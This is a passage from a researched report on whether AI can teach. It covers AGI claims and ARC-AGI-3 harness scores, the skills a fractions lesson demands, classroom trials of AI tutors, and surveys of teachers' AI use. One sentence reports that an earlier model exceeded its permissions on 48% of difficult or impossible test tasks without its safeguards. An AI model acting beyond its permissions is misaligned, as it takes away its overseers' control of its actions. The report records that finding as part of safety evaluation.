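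Marcus also made a bet with Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and if it can't, Brundage will give $20,000. The two men said in advance what would change their minds, and a panel of judges will decide the outcome.

### Comparing Astra with the proposed tests

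A week after the launch, AGI Society, which runs a research conference on AGI, compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed for AGI. It found many such tests, but none that is generally accepted. The oldest is Alan Turing's imitation game, which a machine passes by conversing like a person. To pass the Lovelace Test, a machine must create something that its designers cannot explain from its design. In the Coffee Test, a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and in the Robot Student Test it has to enrol at a university and earn a degree. Nilsson's Employment Test measures how many ordinary human jobs machines can do acceptably. Teaching would be one of many such jobs.

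Nobody had run most of these on Astra. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society could point to evidence from earlier GPT models but not to results for Astra itself. Most of what it had were benchmark scores, and they were uneven:

- 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath
- 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer
- 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which covers a broad range of professional work
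- 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, with the help of tools

Astra's score for computer use, the ability Brockman had singled out, was well below its score for mathematics.

The society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem within days of the AGI claims, but a more capable internal model had found it, and Astra put the proof into a form that a computer could check. A school that buys one model does not get the abilities of the company's other models.

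### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The most cited evidence for the AGI claims was a result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of computer games from the ARC Prize foundation. François Chollet devised the ARC-AGI series, and the foundation follows his view of intelligence in defining AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

Players of the ARC-AGI-3 games get no instructions. At each step, an AI system receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The system has to find out by experiment which shapes are objects, what its actions do to them and what counts as winning.

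ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test, separate from the main one, in which Astra could write programs. In a maze-like game with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes through the maze. It then added rules for combat, modelled how the patrols moved and compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. In the main test it could not run programs, but it kept notes in its own shorthand, recording where things were and which moves to make in what order.

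To score 100%, a system must complete every level in no more actions than the human baseline. The foundation set the baseline by having about 500 members of the public play the games and, for each level, taking the median number of actions among those who completed it. If the baseline is 40 actions and a system takes 80, it loses marks even though it finishes.

This is a sensible measure of how quickly a system learns a game once it starts playing. It ignores cost and the system's enormous amount of prior training, which Chollet's full definition of intelligence would count. ARC Prize spent almost $19,000 on Astra's best run, whereas it paid human players roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

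### Why Astra has two scores

Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another. The set-ups differed in their "harness", the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down. The second harness also carries the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long.

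Playing in the standard harness is a bit like doing a long puzzle while losing your train of thought after every move and relying on a notepad. In July, before Astra came out, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) criticized this setup and argued for retaining the reasoning and condensing the record. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, scored 38.3% with these settings. Chollet told the site that letting companies use different settings could make comparisons less fair, but that he could accept it if they clearly reported the settings and the cost.

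The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* seems too harsh about Astra's higher score, because the second harness kept only reasoning that Astra had produced itself. The people who set the baseline could remember their own reasoning too. The criticism applies better to Schema, Zeng and colleagues' harness, which tells a model to write each game's rules as a program, test the program and plan with it. With this help, older models reached 99% on the public games in July, when the best score that ARC Prize had verified was under 8%.

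ARC Prize also varied how much Astra reasoned. In the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. When the harness kept Astra's reasoning, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting. Astra's memory seems to have mattered much more than how long it thought about each move. The same may be true of tutoring, where a system that forgets one lesson could waste much of the next finding out again what the pupil doesn't understand.

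ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games are small and closed. They have fixed goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, unlike in most of life.

### Results up to December 2026

Models improved very quickly on ARC-AGI-3. The best score was 0.51% when the test came out in March. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores below 0.5% for two of the leading models of the time. By November several models had almost perfect scores, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, though the gap between the set-ups remained. The standard scores below for models after Astra come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a report on the foundation's end-of-year results.

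| Model | Tested | Standard harness | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | November 2026 | not reported | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest overall score, but Claude Fable 5.2 leads by more than ten points when every model has to rely on its own notes.

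AI has advanced even further in mathematics. Before Astra existed, GPT-5.6 Sol had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. After the Navier–Stokes result, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Bauschard wrote in September that the public evidence did not yet show open-ended invention. That view was reasonable then but is much harder to hold now, at least about mathematics. ARC Prize still sees an "invention gap" between applying known ideas and creating new ones, and plans to test for it with ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027.

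Marcus's doubt about open-ended work has held up better. The research organisation Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them, including the two that top Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch is one small employer with unusual work, so its tasks may not be typical.

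Benchmarks of professional work often leave out teaching. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. They chose the fields where they thought the most advanced models would have the most impact, and teaching was not among them. A model's rank on such a benchmark is only indirect evidence of how well it would teach.

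### One lesson on fractions

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators connect AI's abilities to teaching more directly. They cover nine areas of human ability. Six concern thinking and dealing with people: using language, solving problems, being creative, thinking critically (which includes metacognition, or monitoring one's own thinking), learning and remembering, and interacting socially. The other three concern the physical world: seeing, handling objects and controlling a robot. Each area has a five-level scale that leads up to full human equivalence, with the abilities that are hardest for AI towards the top. Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's education director, wants governments to use the indicators to ask which of a teacher's tasks AI could take over or help with, and what would follow if it moved up a level.

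Keeping the scales separate is useful because a system can be far ahead on one and far behind on another. A single lesson draws on most of them. Suppose a teacher has thirty ten-year-olds who are learning to add fractions, and a girl called Mia writes:

1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5

**Explaining the fraction** mainly requires language and knowledge. A half plus a third is 5/6, because a half is three sixths and a third is two sixths. Current chatbots can explain this clearly, and if the first explanation fails, they can try a number line or a cake. Language models suit this part of the lesson better than the other three.

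**Diagnosing the error** also requires problem solving and metacognition. Mia probably added the tops and then the bottoms, but she might have been rushing or have copied her neighbour. A good teacher might ask her whether 2/5 is more or less than a half. It is less, so by her working, adding a third to a half has made it smaller. If Mia sees the problem, she may only need reminding of the method. If she says that 2/5 is bigger because 2 and 5 are bigger numbers, she has misunderstood what a fraction is, and practising the method won't help much.

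This is the part of teaching that most resembles ARC-AGI-3. The teacher forms a guess about a hidden rule, here the one in Mia's head, and chooses the action that will best test it. Efficiency also matters, because a child will put up with only so many questions. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, which is some reason to expect current systems to be good at choosing the next question. But the games respond the same way every time, whereas Mia might guess, or say she understands so that the questions will stop. The scores show little about whether a system can tell when she is doing this.

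**Noticing distress** depends on social interaction and vision. In a text chat, a pupil who is close to tears may look the same as one who is thinking, because both have stopped typing. A camera would help, but even an accurate system could be a nuisance. Suppose each pupil in a class of 30 is seriously upset in one in 100 lessons, and software detects 90% of these cases but wrongly flags 5% of the others. Over 20 school days with five lessons a day, it would check pupils 3,000 times, catching 27 of the 30 real cases and raising about 149 false alarms. About five out of six alerts would be false, even though about 95% of the software's judgements would be correct.

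A teacher who got nine alerts a day might soon start ignoring them. She would also know things that the camera doesn't record, for instance that Mia's grandmother died last week. Someone could enter such facts into the system, though many parents would object to a company keeping them.

**Managing thirty pupils** requires nearly all nine areas at once, including the physical ones. Software can hold thirty conversations at the same time while a teacher can hold one, so it would easily outperform a teacher if the job were only to answer questions. But it can't stand between two boys who are about to fight, or go and look for a child who hasn't come back from the toilet.

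The tasks also interfere with each other. Mia's mistake is a common one, so the quickest way to help everyone might be to put it on the board and discuss it. Whether that is a good idea depends on whether Mia would be proud or humiliated, and whether the rest of the class would be kind. A system could do well on separate tests of explaining, diagnosing and reading faces and still get this decision wrong.

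### Testing teaching itself

One way to test these skills directly is to give a model questions from the exams that teachers take, which measure its knowledge of teaching rather than its ability to teach. Another is to show it a pupil's wrong answer, ask for a reply and have experienced teachers mark the reply. This is closer to the real task, but it rewards replies that teachers approve of, which may not be the ones children learn most from.

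A third option is to have the model teach a simulated pupil over many turns. This tests whether it can follow up on an answer, and it's cheap enough to repeat thousands of times. But the simulated pupil is usually another language model imitating a child who doesn't understand, say, fractions, and it is unlikely to imitate boredom or distress. A tutor might become very good at teaching such pupils without becoming much better with real ones, so only a trial with children can settle whether they learn more.

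### Responsibility for a class over a year

In all these tests, someone else has set the task. Even in ARC-AGI-3, where players have to discover the goal for themselves, the designers have chosen a goal for them to find. Nobody sets a teacher's tasks in this way, and much of the skill of teaching lies in noticing a problem without being told about it, such as a quiet pupil who has stopped making progress.

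Feedback also comes slowly. A teacher may not find out whether a fractions lesson worked until the class starts percentages months later, and by then she has to work out whether any problems came from the lesson, the summer holiday or something at home. The ARC-AGI-3 results make memory look especially important here, since a model can lose 30 points within a single game because of what the software keeps between moves. An AI tutor's performance over a school year could therefore depend heavily on what its makers and the law allow it to remember about a child.

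Johnson criticises economic definitions of AGI for valuing productivity above qualities such as care, responsibility and ethical judgement, which matter a great deal in a primary school. Companies test part of this. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would exceed their permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A school would want that improvement in any system that can act on pupil records. But being responsible for someone also means answering for mistakes. If an AI tutor misses signs that a child is being abused, a parent will want to speak to a person who had a duty to notice.

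Schools can't test new teachers for a year before hiring them. They rely on qualifications, an interview and perhaps an observed lesson, then supervise the new teacher for a while. This works fairly well because people's abilities tend to go together. An adult who can explain fractions and talk sensibly about children can almost certainly also tell when a child is crying. The same inference is unsafe for machines, as Chollet argues about chess, because a machine can be excellent at one task and very bad at another that any adult finds easy. A school therefore has reason to ask for more evidence from an AI teacher than from a human one with the same exam results, and to supervise it for longer.

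## Classroom trials of narrow tutors and general-purpose chatbots

Trials with students have not so far shown that general-purpose chatbots teach better than software built for a single subject, such as algebra. Specialised tutors were raising test scores well before ChatGPT, and in one trial, teenagers who used an ordinary chatbot ended up worse at maths than those who used textbooks. Many of the best recent results come from general models deliberately restricted for teaching.

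### How an intelligent tutoring system works

An intelligent tutoring system combines models of the subject, the student and how to teach. Baker (2021) says in *Artificial intelligence in education: Bringing it all together* that most are sophisticated in only one of these and very simple in the others.

The subject model breaks a topic into small skills and records which skills each problem needs. To solve 3x + 5 = 20, for example, a pupil has to subtract 5 from both sides and then divide by 3. The model may also include common mistakes. If a pupil writes 3x = 25, the software can infer that she added 5 to the right-hand side instead of subtracting it, and show her a hint that someone wrote for that mistake.

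The student model estimates which skills the pupil has, and the teaching model uses the estimate to choose the next step. The usual rule is mastery learning, in which pupils practise a skill until the software estimates that they have very likely learned it, and only then move on. Teachers tried this before computers, but thirty pupils at different points are hard to manage.

A common way to make the estimate is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson published in 1995. In its basic form it needs four probabilities for each skill. Suppose they are as follows for a pupil who is learning to add fractions:

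- The chance that she already knows the skill is 0.40.
- The chance that she slips, getting a problem wrong although she knows the skill, is 0.10.
- The chance that she guesses correctly without knowing it is 0.20.
- The chance that she learns the skill from one practice problem is 0.15.

She gets the first problem right. Either she knew the skill and did not slip, which has a probability of 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36, or she did not know it and guessed, which has a probability of 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12. The chance that she knew the skill is therefore:

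0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75

She may also have learned something from the problem. There is a 25% chance that she didn't know the skill beforehand, and 15% of that adds 0.04, so the new estimate is 0.79. If she had got the problem wrong, the same steps would have given 0.22.

A second correct answer raises the estimate just above 0.95, a common threshold for mastery, and the software moves her on. Two answers are not much evidence, and the result depends heavily on her chance of guessing correctly. With true-or-false questions, which she could guess correctly half the time, she would need five correct answers in a row.

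The method keeps a running estimate of what a pupil knows but, unlike a chatbot, provides no way to ask her why she gave a wrong answer.

### Results from specialised tutors

In 2011 the computer scientist Kurt VanLehn compared studies of human and computer tutoring. Human tutors raised results by an average of 0.79 standard deviations relative to no tutoring, and computer tutors that responded to each step of a student's working raised them by 0.76.

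James Kulik and J. D. Fletcher's 2016 review of 50 evaluations found a large median effect of 0.66. The average effect was 0.73 on tests that researchers or teachers had written for the evaluations, but only 0.13 on standardised tests.

Standardised tests show smaller effects partly because they cover much more than the software taught. Suppose a class uses a tutor for a month and its average mark on a 20-question fractions test rises from 10 to 15. If the standard deviation is 5 marks, the effect size is 1.0. A standardised maths test might have 40 questions, of which four are about fractions. The same pupils now get three of those four right instead of two, so their average rises by one mark. If the standard deviation on this test is 8 marks, the effect size is about 0.13, although the pupils have learned just as much. Specially written tests can also exaggerate learning, because their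 questions may look like the ones in the software.

In a trial published in 2014, the RAND Corporation compared Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, a course that combined ordinary lessons with specialised tutoring software, against existing algebra courses in 147 schools across seven American states. RAND found no significant effect in the first year. In the second year, high school students who took the course scored about 0.20 standard deviations higher on a standardised algebra test, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 58th. The gain in middle schools was not statistically significant. Teachers may have needed a year to learn how to use the course, which would be a small example of the adoption lag.

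Effects also tend to shrink at scale because students use the software less. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) put the usual effect of maths practice software in experiments at 0.05 to 0.20 standard deviations. They warn that the most striking results often come from the small minority of students who choose to use a platform heavily and might have done well anyway.

Schools can get much more out of existing software by supervising its use more closely, without waiting for better AI. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal (2026), in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, tested this in India with Khan Academy, a free platform of videos and exercises. Their programme protected pupils' weekly practice time, supervised them in class and monitored their progress. Pupils' use rose from 7.2 to 47.4 minutes a week, and their maths results rose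 by almost half a standard deviation over 31 weeks.

### An ordinary chatbot against one that gives hints

The best-known trial of a general-purpose chatbot took place in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes had four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised it and then took a closed-book exam without computers.

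The classes differed only in how students practiced. One group had just their textbook and notes. A second group also had GPT-4 in a plain chat window, instructed to act as a tutor and help solve the problem. A third group had a version that gave hints instead of answers. Teachers had supplied it with the correct solution to each problem, common student mistakes and advice on how to respond to those mistakes.

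| Group | Practice score, with the tool | Exam score, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Hints only | 64.5% | 31.7% |

(The chatbot scores are adjusted for differences such as students' previous grades.)

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by about half but lowered exam scores by 17% (5.4 percentage points, or about 0.2 standard deviations). Students with the hint version more than doubled their practice scores but did no better or worse in the exam than students with textbooks. A school judging the tools by practice scores would have considered both very successful. The students' own assessments were not much more reliable. Those with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with hints overestimated how well they had done in the exam.

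Bastani and colleagues considered two explanations for the harm. GPT-4 might have misled students, since it got the practice problems right only 51% of the time when asked for the answer. Or students might have copied its answers without thinking through the problems themselves. The evidence favoured the second explanation. Students' most common message was "What is the answer?", and the chatbot's logical errors on a practice problem did not significantly worsen the harm on the matching exam problem.

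Current models would make far fewer mistakes on high school maths, but if copying caused the harm, the result may still apply, because students can copy from a more accurate chatbot just as easily.

Something similar seems to have happened outside experiments, when students used a specialised tutor. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12: A November 2026 Review*, Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026) report an analysis by Rismanchian and colleagues of 3.2 million interactions with ALEKS, an adaptive maths platform. After ChatGPT's release, older students started spending less time on problems they could easily paste into a chatbot than on problems with graphs, which are harder to paste. Under later supervision, their odds of solving the pasteable problems correctly had fallen by about 25% relative to the others. The researchers did not observe students using ChatGPT, so the evidence is indirect,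 but it is hard to think of another reason why the type of problem would matter in this way.

Copying answers from a chatbot also undermines a specialised tutor's calculation of what a pupil knows. The pupil can answer correctly whether or not she has the skill, so a correct answer is almost no evidence that she has it. If the software is still set to a 20% chance that a pupil without the skill will guess correctly, it will record that she has mastered fractions after two pasted answers.

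### Trials with better results

Research has grown quickly since the Turkish trial. In March 2026, Stanford University's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 800 papers and found only 20 with strong causal evidence. None of the 20 tested a tool for students in American schools. By November, Walker and colleagues had found 52 strong papers, five of which tested tools for students in American schools, but most of the new research was on university students and other adults.

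Several trials are more encouraging than Bastani and colleagues' results. The table includes some that used AI to support human teachers or tutors.

| Trial | Students | What they used, and the comparison | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and colleagues, 2025 | 194 physics undergraduates at Harvard | An AI tutor built for the course; an active-learning class | Two lessons | Learning gains about twice as large |
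| Tutor CoPilot, 2025 | 1,800 American pupils with 900 tutors | Human tutors who saw AI suggestions; human tutors who didn't | Two months | 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic |
| World Bank, Nigeria, 2025 | First-year senior secondary pupils | Microsoft Copilot after school; no extra programme | Six weeks | 0.23 standard deviations in English |
| LearnLM and Eedi, 2025 | 165 British pupils aged 13–15 | AI messages that a tutor checked; a human tutor alone | Seven weeks | 66.2% correct on a new topic, against 60.7% |
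| LearnLM and Fab AI, 2026 | 1,423 pupils in Sierra Leone, grades 7–8 | Google's Guided Learning in half of maths lessons; ordinary lessons | Eight weeks | 0.26 standard deviations in maths |
| Chung and colleagues, 2026 | 770 Taiwanese high school students | A GPT-4o tutor that adapted the order of problems; the same tutor with a fixed order | Five months | 0.15 standard deviations on a programming exam without AI |

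Kestin and colleagues' result is good evidence that AI can teach motivated adults a well-prepared lesson. It is the most impressive result at first sight, because they compared AI with a well-designed class instead of a dull lecture. But their students were Harvard undergraduates, the AI tutor came with material built for those particular lessons, and the students took the test straight afterwards.

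In the Nigerian trial, pupils who used Copilot also got extra hours of English after school with a teacher present, and the comparison group did not. Some of the gain probably came from the additional time. A stricter trial would have given the comparison group the same number of extra hours without AI.

In both the Tutor CoPilot and Eedi trials, a person stayed in charge. Tutor CoPilot suggested replies to human tutors, and pupils of less experienced and lower-rated tutors gained the most. On Eedi's platform, a chat opened when a pupil's answer revealed a misconception. LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, drafted the tutor's messages, and an expert checked each one before sending it. LearnLM made few mistakes, but the trial tested it under close supervision.

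The trial in Sierra Leone is closer to ordinary schooling. Teachers set the objectives, pupils worked in pairs with prompts that guided them, and the class discussed what they had done. These steps changed the lesson substantially, so the AI may not account for all of the gains. Pupils who were already better at maths gained more, so the programme could widen gaps even while raising the average.

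In the Taiwanese trial, every student had the same GPT-4o tutor, so the gain came from choosing problems according to how each student was learning. Specialised tutors have always done this, and it still helped students who had a general chatbot.

AI may already prepare adults for exams as well as human tutors do. *StudentBench* (2026) tested AI and human tutors on the GRE, an admissions exam for American graduate schools, and reports equivalent gains overall. One AI tutor matched an expert human at about 918 times lower cost per percentage point gained. These results may not apply to schools, because people studying for the GRE have usually chosen to study and most 12-year-olds in a maths class have not.

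### Tutors that pupils hardly use

The longest large trial of an AI tutor in ordinary schools tested Khanmigo, which Khan Academy launched in 2023 to coach pupils through its exercises without giving them answers. Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose grades within 18 middle schools in Tennessee. For two school years, pupils in those grades who were behind in maths used Khan Academy with Khanmigo in their daily remedial sessions. Pupils in the other grades had their usual teaching, worksheets and, in 14 of the schools, other practice software.

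The programme raised scores on a standardised test by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. That average includes pupils who stopped using it because they had improved enough to leave the remedial sessions. The implied gain for a pupil who took part throughout the second year is 0.14 standard deviations. Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, emphasises this figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. It is a reasonable estimate of the benefit of taking part fully, but it will be too high if pupils who left kept benefiting from what they had learned.

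It is unclear whether the AI contributed to these gains, because the exercises alone could explain them. Students gained 0.0072 standard deviations per hour of practice. Another study of Khan Academy without Khanmigo had found a gain of 0.0047 per hour, rising to 0.0086 in the classrooms that used their time best.

One likely reason is that pupils rarely talked to the tutor. In the second year 96% of them tried it, but the median pupil sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Many of the rest were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, clicks on suggested prompts, or messages like "idk". When Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically in January 2026, pupils' use of it did not noticeably change.

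Younger children were no more eager to use an AI reading tutor. *Access is Not Enough*, by Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, describes two trials in which some children used the tutor alone and others had a person beside them offering encouragement. The trials included 355 children in grades 1 to 5, according to The 74's *Even With Human Help, Kids Need Motivation to Use AI Tutors*. Nearly half of those working alone never used the tutor, even though schools had set aside time for it. Encouragement added one to four minutes of use a week and did not improve reading. Robinson said in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) that this doesn't necessarily mean AI tutoring fails, because the children never got close to the recommended amount of tutoring.

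These results suggest that a better explanation of fractions would not have helped most of the pupils in Tennessee, because they did not ask for one. Pupils can easily ignore software, but it is awkward to ignore a human tutor who sits down next to them and starts talking. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for a keen student, but that "most students don't use it that way".

Changing the rules for practice questions might give pupils more reason to use a tutor. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues tested this in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026) with more than 6,000 middle school pupils in the same Tennessee district. All used the same maths platform for one class period, but only half got its AI tutor. Separately, half of all the pupils had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Under this rule, pupils gain little by extracting an answer from the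 tutor, because they still have to get the next question right on their own.

The AI slowed pupils down but made them more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake. A week later, among pupils under the three-in-a-row rule, those with AI scored about three percentage points higher on one of the questions they had practised. That difference was only marginally significant, and there was almost no difference on the matching question from a topic they had not practised. Across all pupils, the AI did not improve results on the later test. Oreopoulos and colleagues reasonably describe the gains as modest. Their design is still one of the most informative, because both groups had the same videos, exercises and worked solutions and differed only in whether they had the language model.

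### Whether chatbots should withhold answers

*Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) describes the evidence for language-model tutors as discouraging. It notes that in both the Turkish and Khanmigo trials, the designers had told the AI to withhold answers. This may well have kept pupils from copying, but it did not clearly teach them more.

Other trials suggest that giving answers is sometimes better. In a trial by Cao and colleagues, reported by Walker and colleagues, GPT-5 responded to the work of 199 American college students. Students who immediately got the correct answer and an explanation did better on a later test than those who first got encouragement and hints. Fütterer and colleagues gave 241 German pupils in grades 7 to 9 either standard ChatGPT or versions that also prompted them to think about learning strategies or the value of the subject. The extra prompts did not improve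 learning.

An ordinary chatbot can also help adults learn. Contractor and Reyes asked 211 American undergraduates to learn an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay about it, using either generative AI or traditional resources. The AI group knew more about the topic immediately afterward and a week later. Students who used AI mainly for explanations retained their gains better than those who used it mainly to draft the essay. However, the students chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

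One explanation for the conflicting results is that an answer does less harm after a student has tried the problem. In Cao and colleagues' trial, the AI commented on work students had already submitted, whereas the Turkish students could ask for the answer before thinking about the problem. But when Singh and colleagues made graduate students write their own debugging hints before seeing the AI's, they found no significant difference in later test results. Students' age and motivation may matter more than the exact rule about when they can see the AI's help.

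The Turkish trial does not show whether withholding answers removed the harm, because the hint version also had correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, which the ordinary chatbot lacked. Researchers would need to test a third chatbot that had the same material but was free to give answers. If students did as well with it as with the hint version, the added material, rather than the restriction, would explain why the harm disappeared.

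### General models and specialised teaching

No trial here directly compares a modern chatbot with an established tutoring system such as Cognitive Tutor over a full school year, and comparing averages across studies is unreliable. *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 35 experiments with 4,193 participants in which ChatGPT improved learning outcomes by 0.67 standard deviations, almost exactly the median that Kulik and Fletcher found for specialised tutors. This does not show that the two teach equally well, because nearly all the ChatGPT studies used it as a supplement, and the figure could be as sensitive to the choice of test as Kulik and Fletcher's was.

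The evidence suggests that the most useful products combine narrow and general tools. A general model can discuss almost any mistake in ordinary language, including mistakes that the designers of older tutors could not prepare for. Teachers or developers then add a narrower plan for what to teach, when to help and when to move on. A school choosing a tool would do better to look at this plan than at whether the tool is "narrow" or "general".

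The need for restrictions could mean that generality is a disadvantage in teaching, because a system that can do everything will also do the homework, or that the models of 2023 had poor judgement. Human tutors can do the homework too, but they don't need such restrictions because they can tell when giving an answer would stop a child from learning. A more capable AI might also be able to judge this, and so need fewer rules. Cao and colleagues' results are a reason to hope so, since always holding back was the wrong policy for their students.

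Better judgement would not solve the whole problem, because students can still use an ordinary chatbot at home. In Turkey, a teacher and another member of staff attended every session to make sure students did not open other programs. Supervised practice in class may therefore matter more as general models improve, which is nearly the opposite of the idea that good AI would let children learn without schools.

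Better models have not clearly produced better learning. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between studies that used different versions of ChatGPT, although GPT-4 reasons much better than GPT-3.5. It suggests that ordinary teaching tasks may rarely have needed the extra ability. That sounds plausible for explaining a textbook chapter, but it may be less true of working out why a child is stuck or tracking her progress over a year, which the newest models might do much better.

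### What the trials have not tested

Most of the trials were very short. Walker and colleagues mention gains that lasted between three days and a week, and say the evidence does not yet show whether AI produces long-term learning. In one of the longer follow-ups, Barcaui asked 85 Brazilian business students to prepare a presentation with or without ChatGPT, and those who had used it did worse on a surprise test 45 days later. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), Adak, Hazra and colleagues conclude that AI tutors can improve learning under the right conditions, but find especially little evidence on whether students remember what they learned or can apply it to new problems.

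The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. Walker and colleagues included papers published up to June, so none could have tested the models released that autumn. Trials that last a school year will always lag behind the newest models. The findings about students are likely to stay relevant longer than those about the software, since teenagers will probably still want to copy answers in 2030, while GPT-4's mistakes in Turkey are already out of date.

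In the school trials, teachers or other adults remained responsible for the class. They chose the topic, kept order and got pupils to open the laptop, and in some trials they also checked the AI's messages. Even where AI performed as well as a human tutor, it was doing one part of a teacher's job, with one pupil at a time.

Testing whether AI could take over a teacher's whole job would require a different kind of trial. Researchers would have to assign some classes at random to a system that planned and taught a subject for a year, with an adult present only for safety, and compare their exam results with those of classes with ordinary teachers. They would also need to follow the pupils into the next year and measure attendance, behaviour and how many had given up on the subject. Parents might reasonably refuse to let their children take part until smaller trials, such as a single unit lasting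 a few weeks, had gone well.

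## What the use of AI in schools shows

Most American teachers and teenagers now use AI for school, four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI has changed how teachers prepare lessons and how pupils do homework, but there is very little sign that it has changed who teaches or how pupils earn qualifications.

### How many teachers and pupils use AI

The most quoted figures come from RAND. Diliberti, Schwartz and colleagues (2024), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in K–12 Classrooms*, surveyed 1,020 American teachers in autumn 2023. Of these, 18% were using AI for teaching and another 15% had tried it at least once. In 2025, 53% of English, maths and science teachers told RAND they used AI for instructional tasks, and 54% of middle and high school students said they used it for school.

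The two teacher figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers every subject and the second only three. The second is better compared with the 25% that Kaufman, Woo and colleagues found for the same three subjects in 2023–24, in *Uneven Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tools Among U.S. Teachers and Principals*. On that comparison, teachers' use of AI roughly doubled in a year.

RAND's definition of AI was also broad. Kaufman and colleagues told teachers that AI included chatbots, adaptive learning systems such as Khan Academy, and assistants such as Alexa. A maths teacher who set Khan Academy exercises could have said yes without using a chatbot. But few seem to have taken the definition that literally, since only about a fifth of maths teachers said yes, roughly half the share among English and science teachers.

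Other organisations have produced quite different figures.

| Organisation | Period | Teachers | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Autumn 2023 | All subjects | Using AI for teaching | 18% |
| RAND | 2023–24 | English, maths, science | Planning or teaching | 25% |
| RAND | 2025 | English, maths, science | Instructional tasks | 53% |
| Gallup | 2024–25 | All public school teachers | Any use for work | 60% |
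| Education Week | 2025 | All teachers | "A little", "some" or "a lot" | 61% |
| Center for Democracy & Technology | 2024–25 | All teachers | Any use | 85% |

The Gallup figure comes from Ash, in *Three in 10 Teachers Use AI Weekly, Saving Six Weeks a Year*. Gallup recruited its 2,232 teachers from RAND's own panel, so the gap between 53% and 60% probably comes more from the questions and the subjects covered than from how the two organisations find teachers. The 85% comes from GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026). Because figures for about the same period vary so widely, a difference of a few points between two different surveys is not evidence that AI use has changed.

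Trends within a single survey are more reliable. *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here's Why* (Langreo, 2026) reports that the share of teachers using AI in Education Week's surveys was 34% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 61% in 2025. Growth then seems to have stopped. *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) reports that Education Week found use held steady over the following year. *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) gives Gallup's latest figure as 59%, almost the same as the year before.

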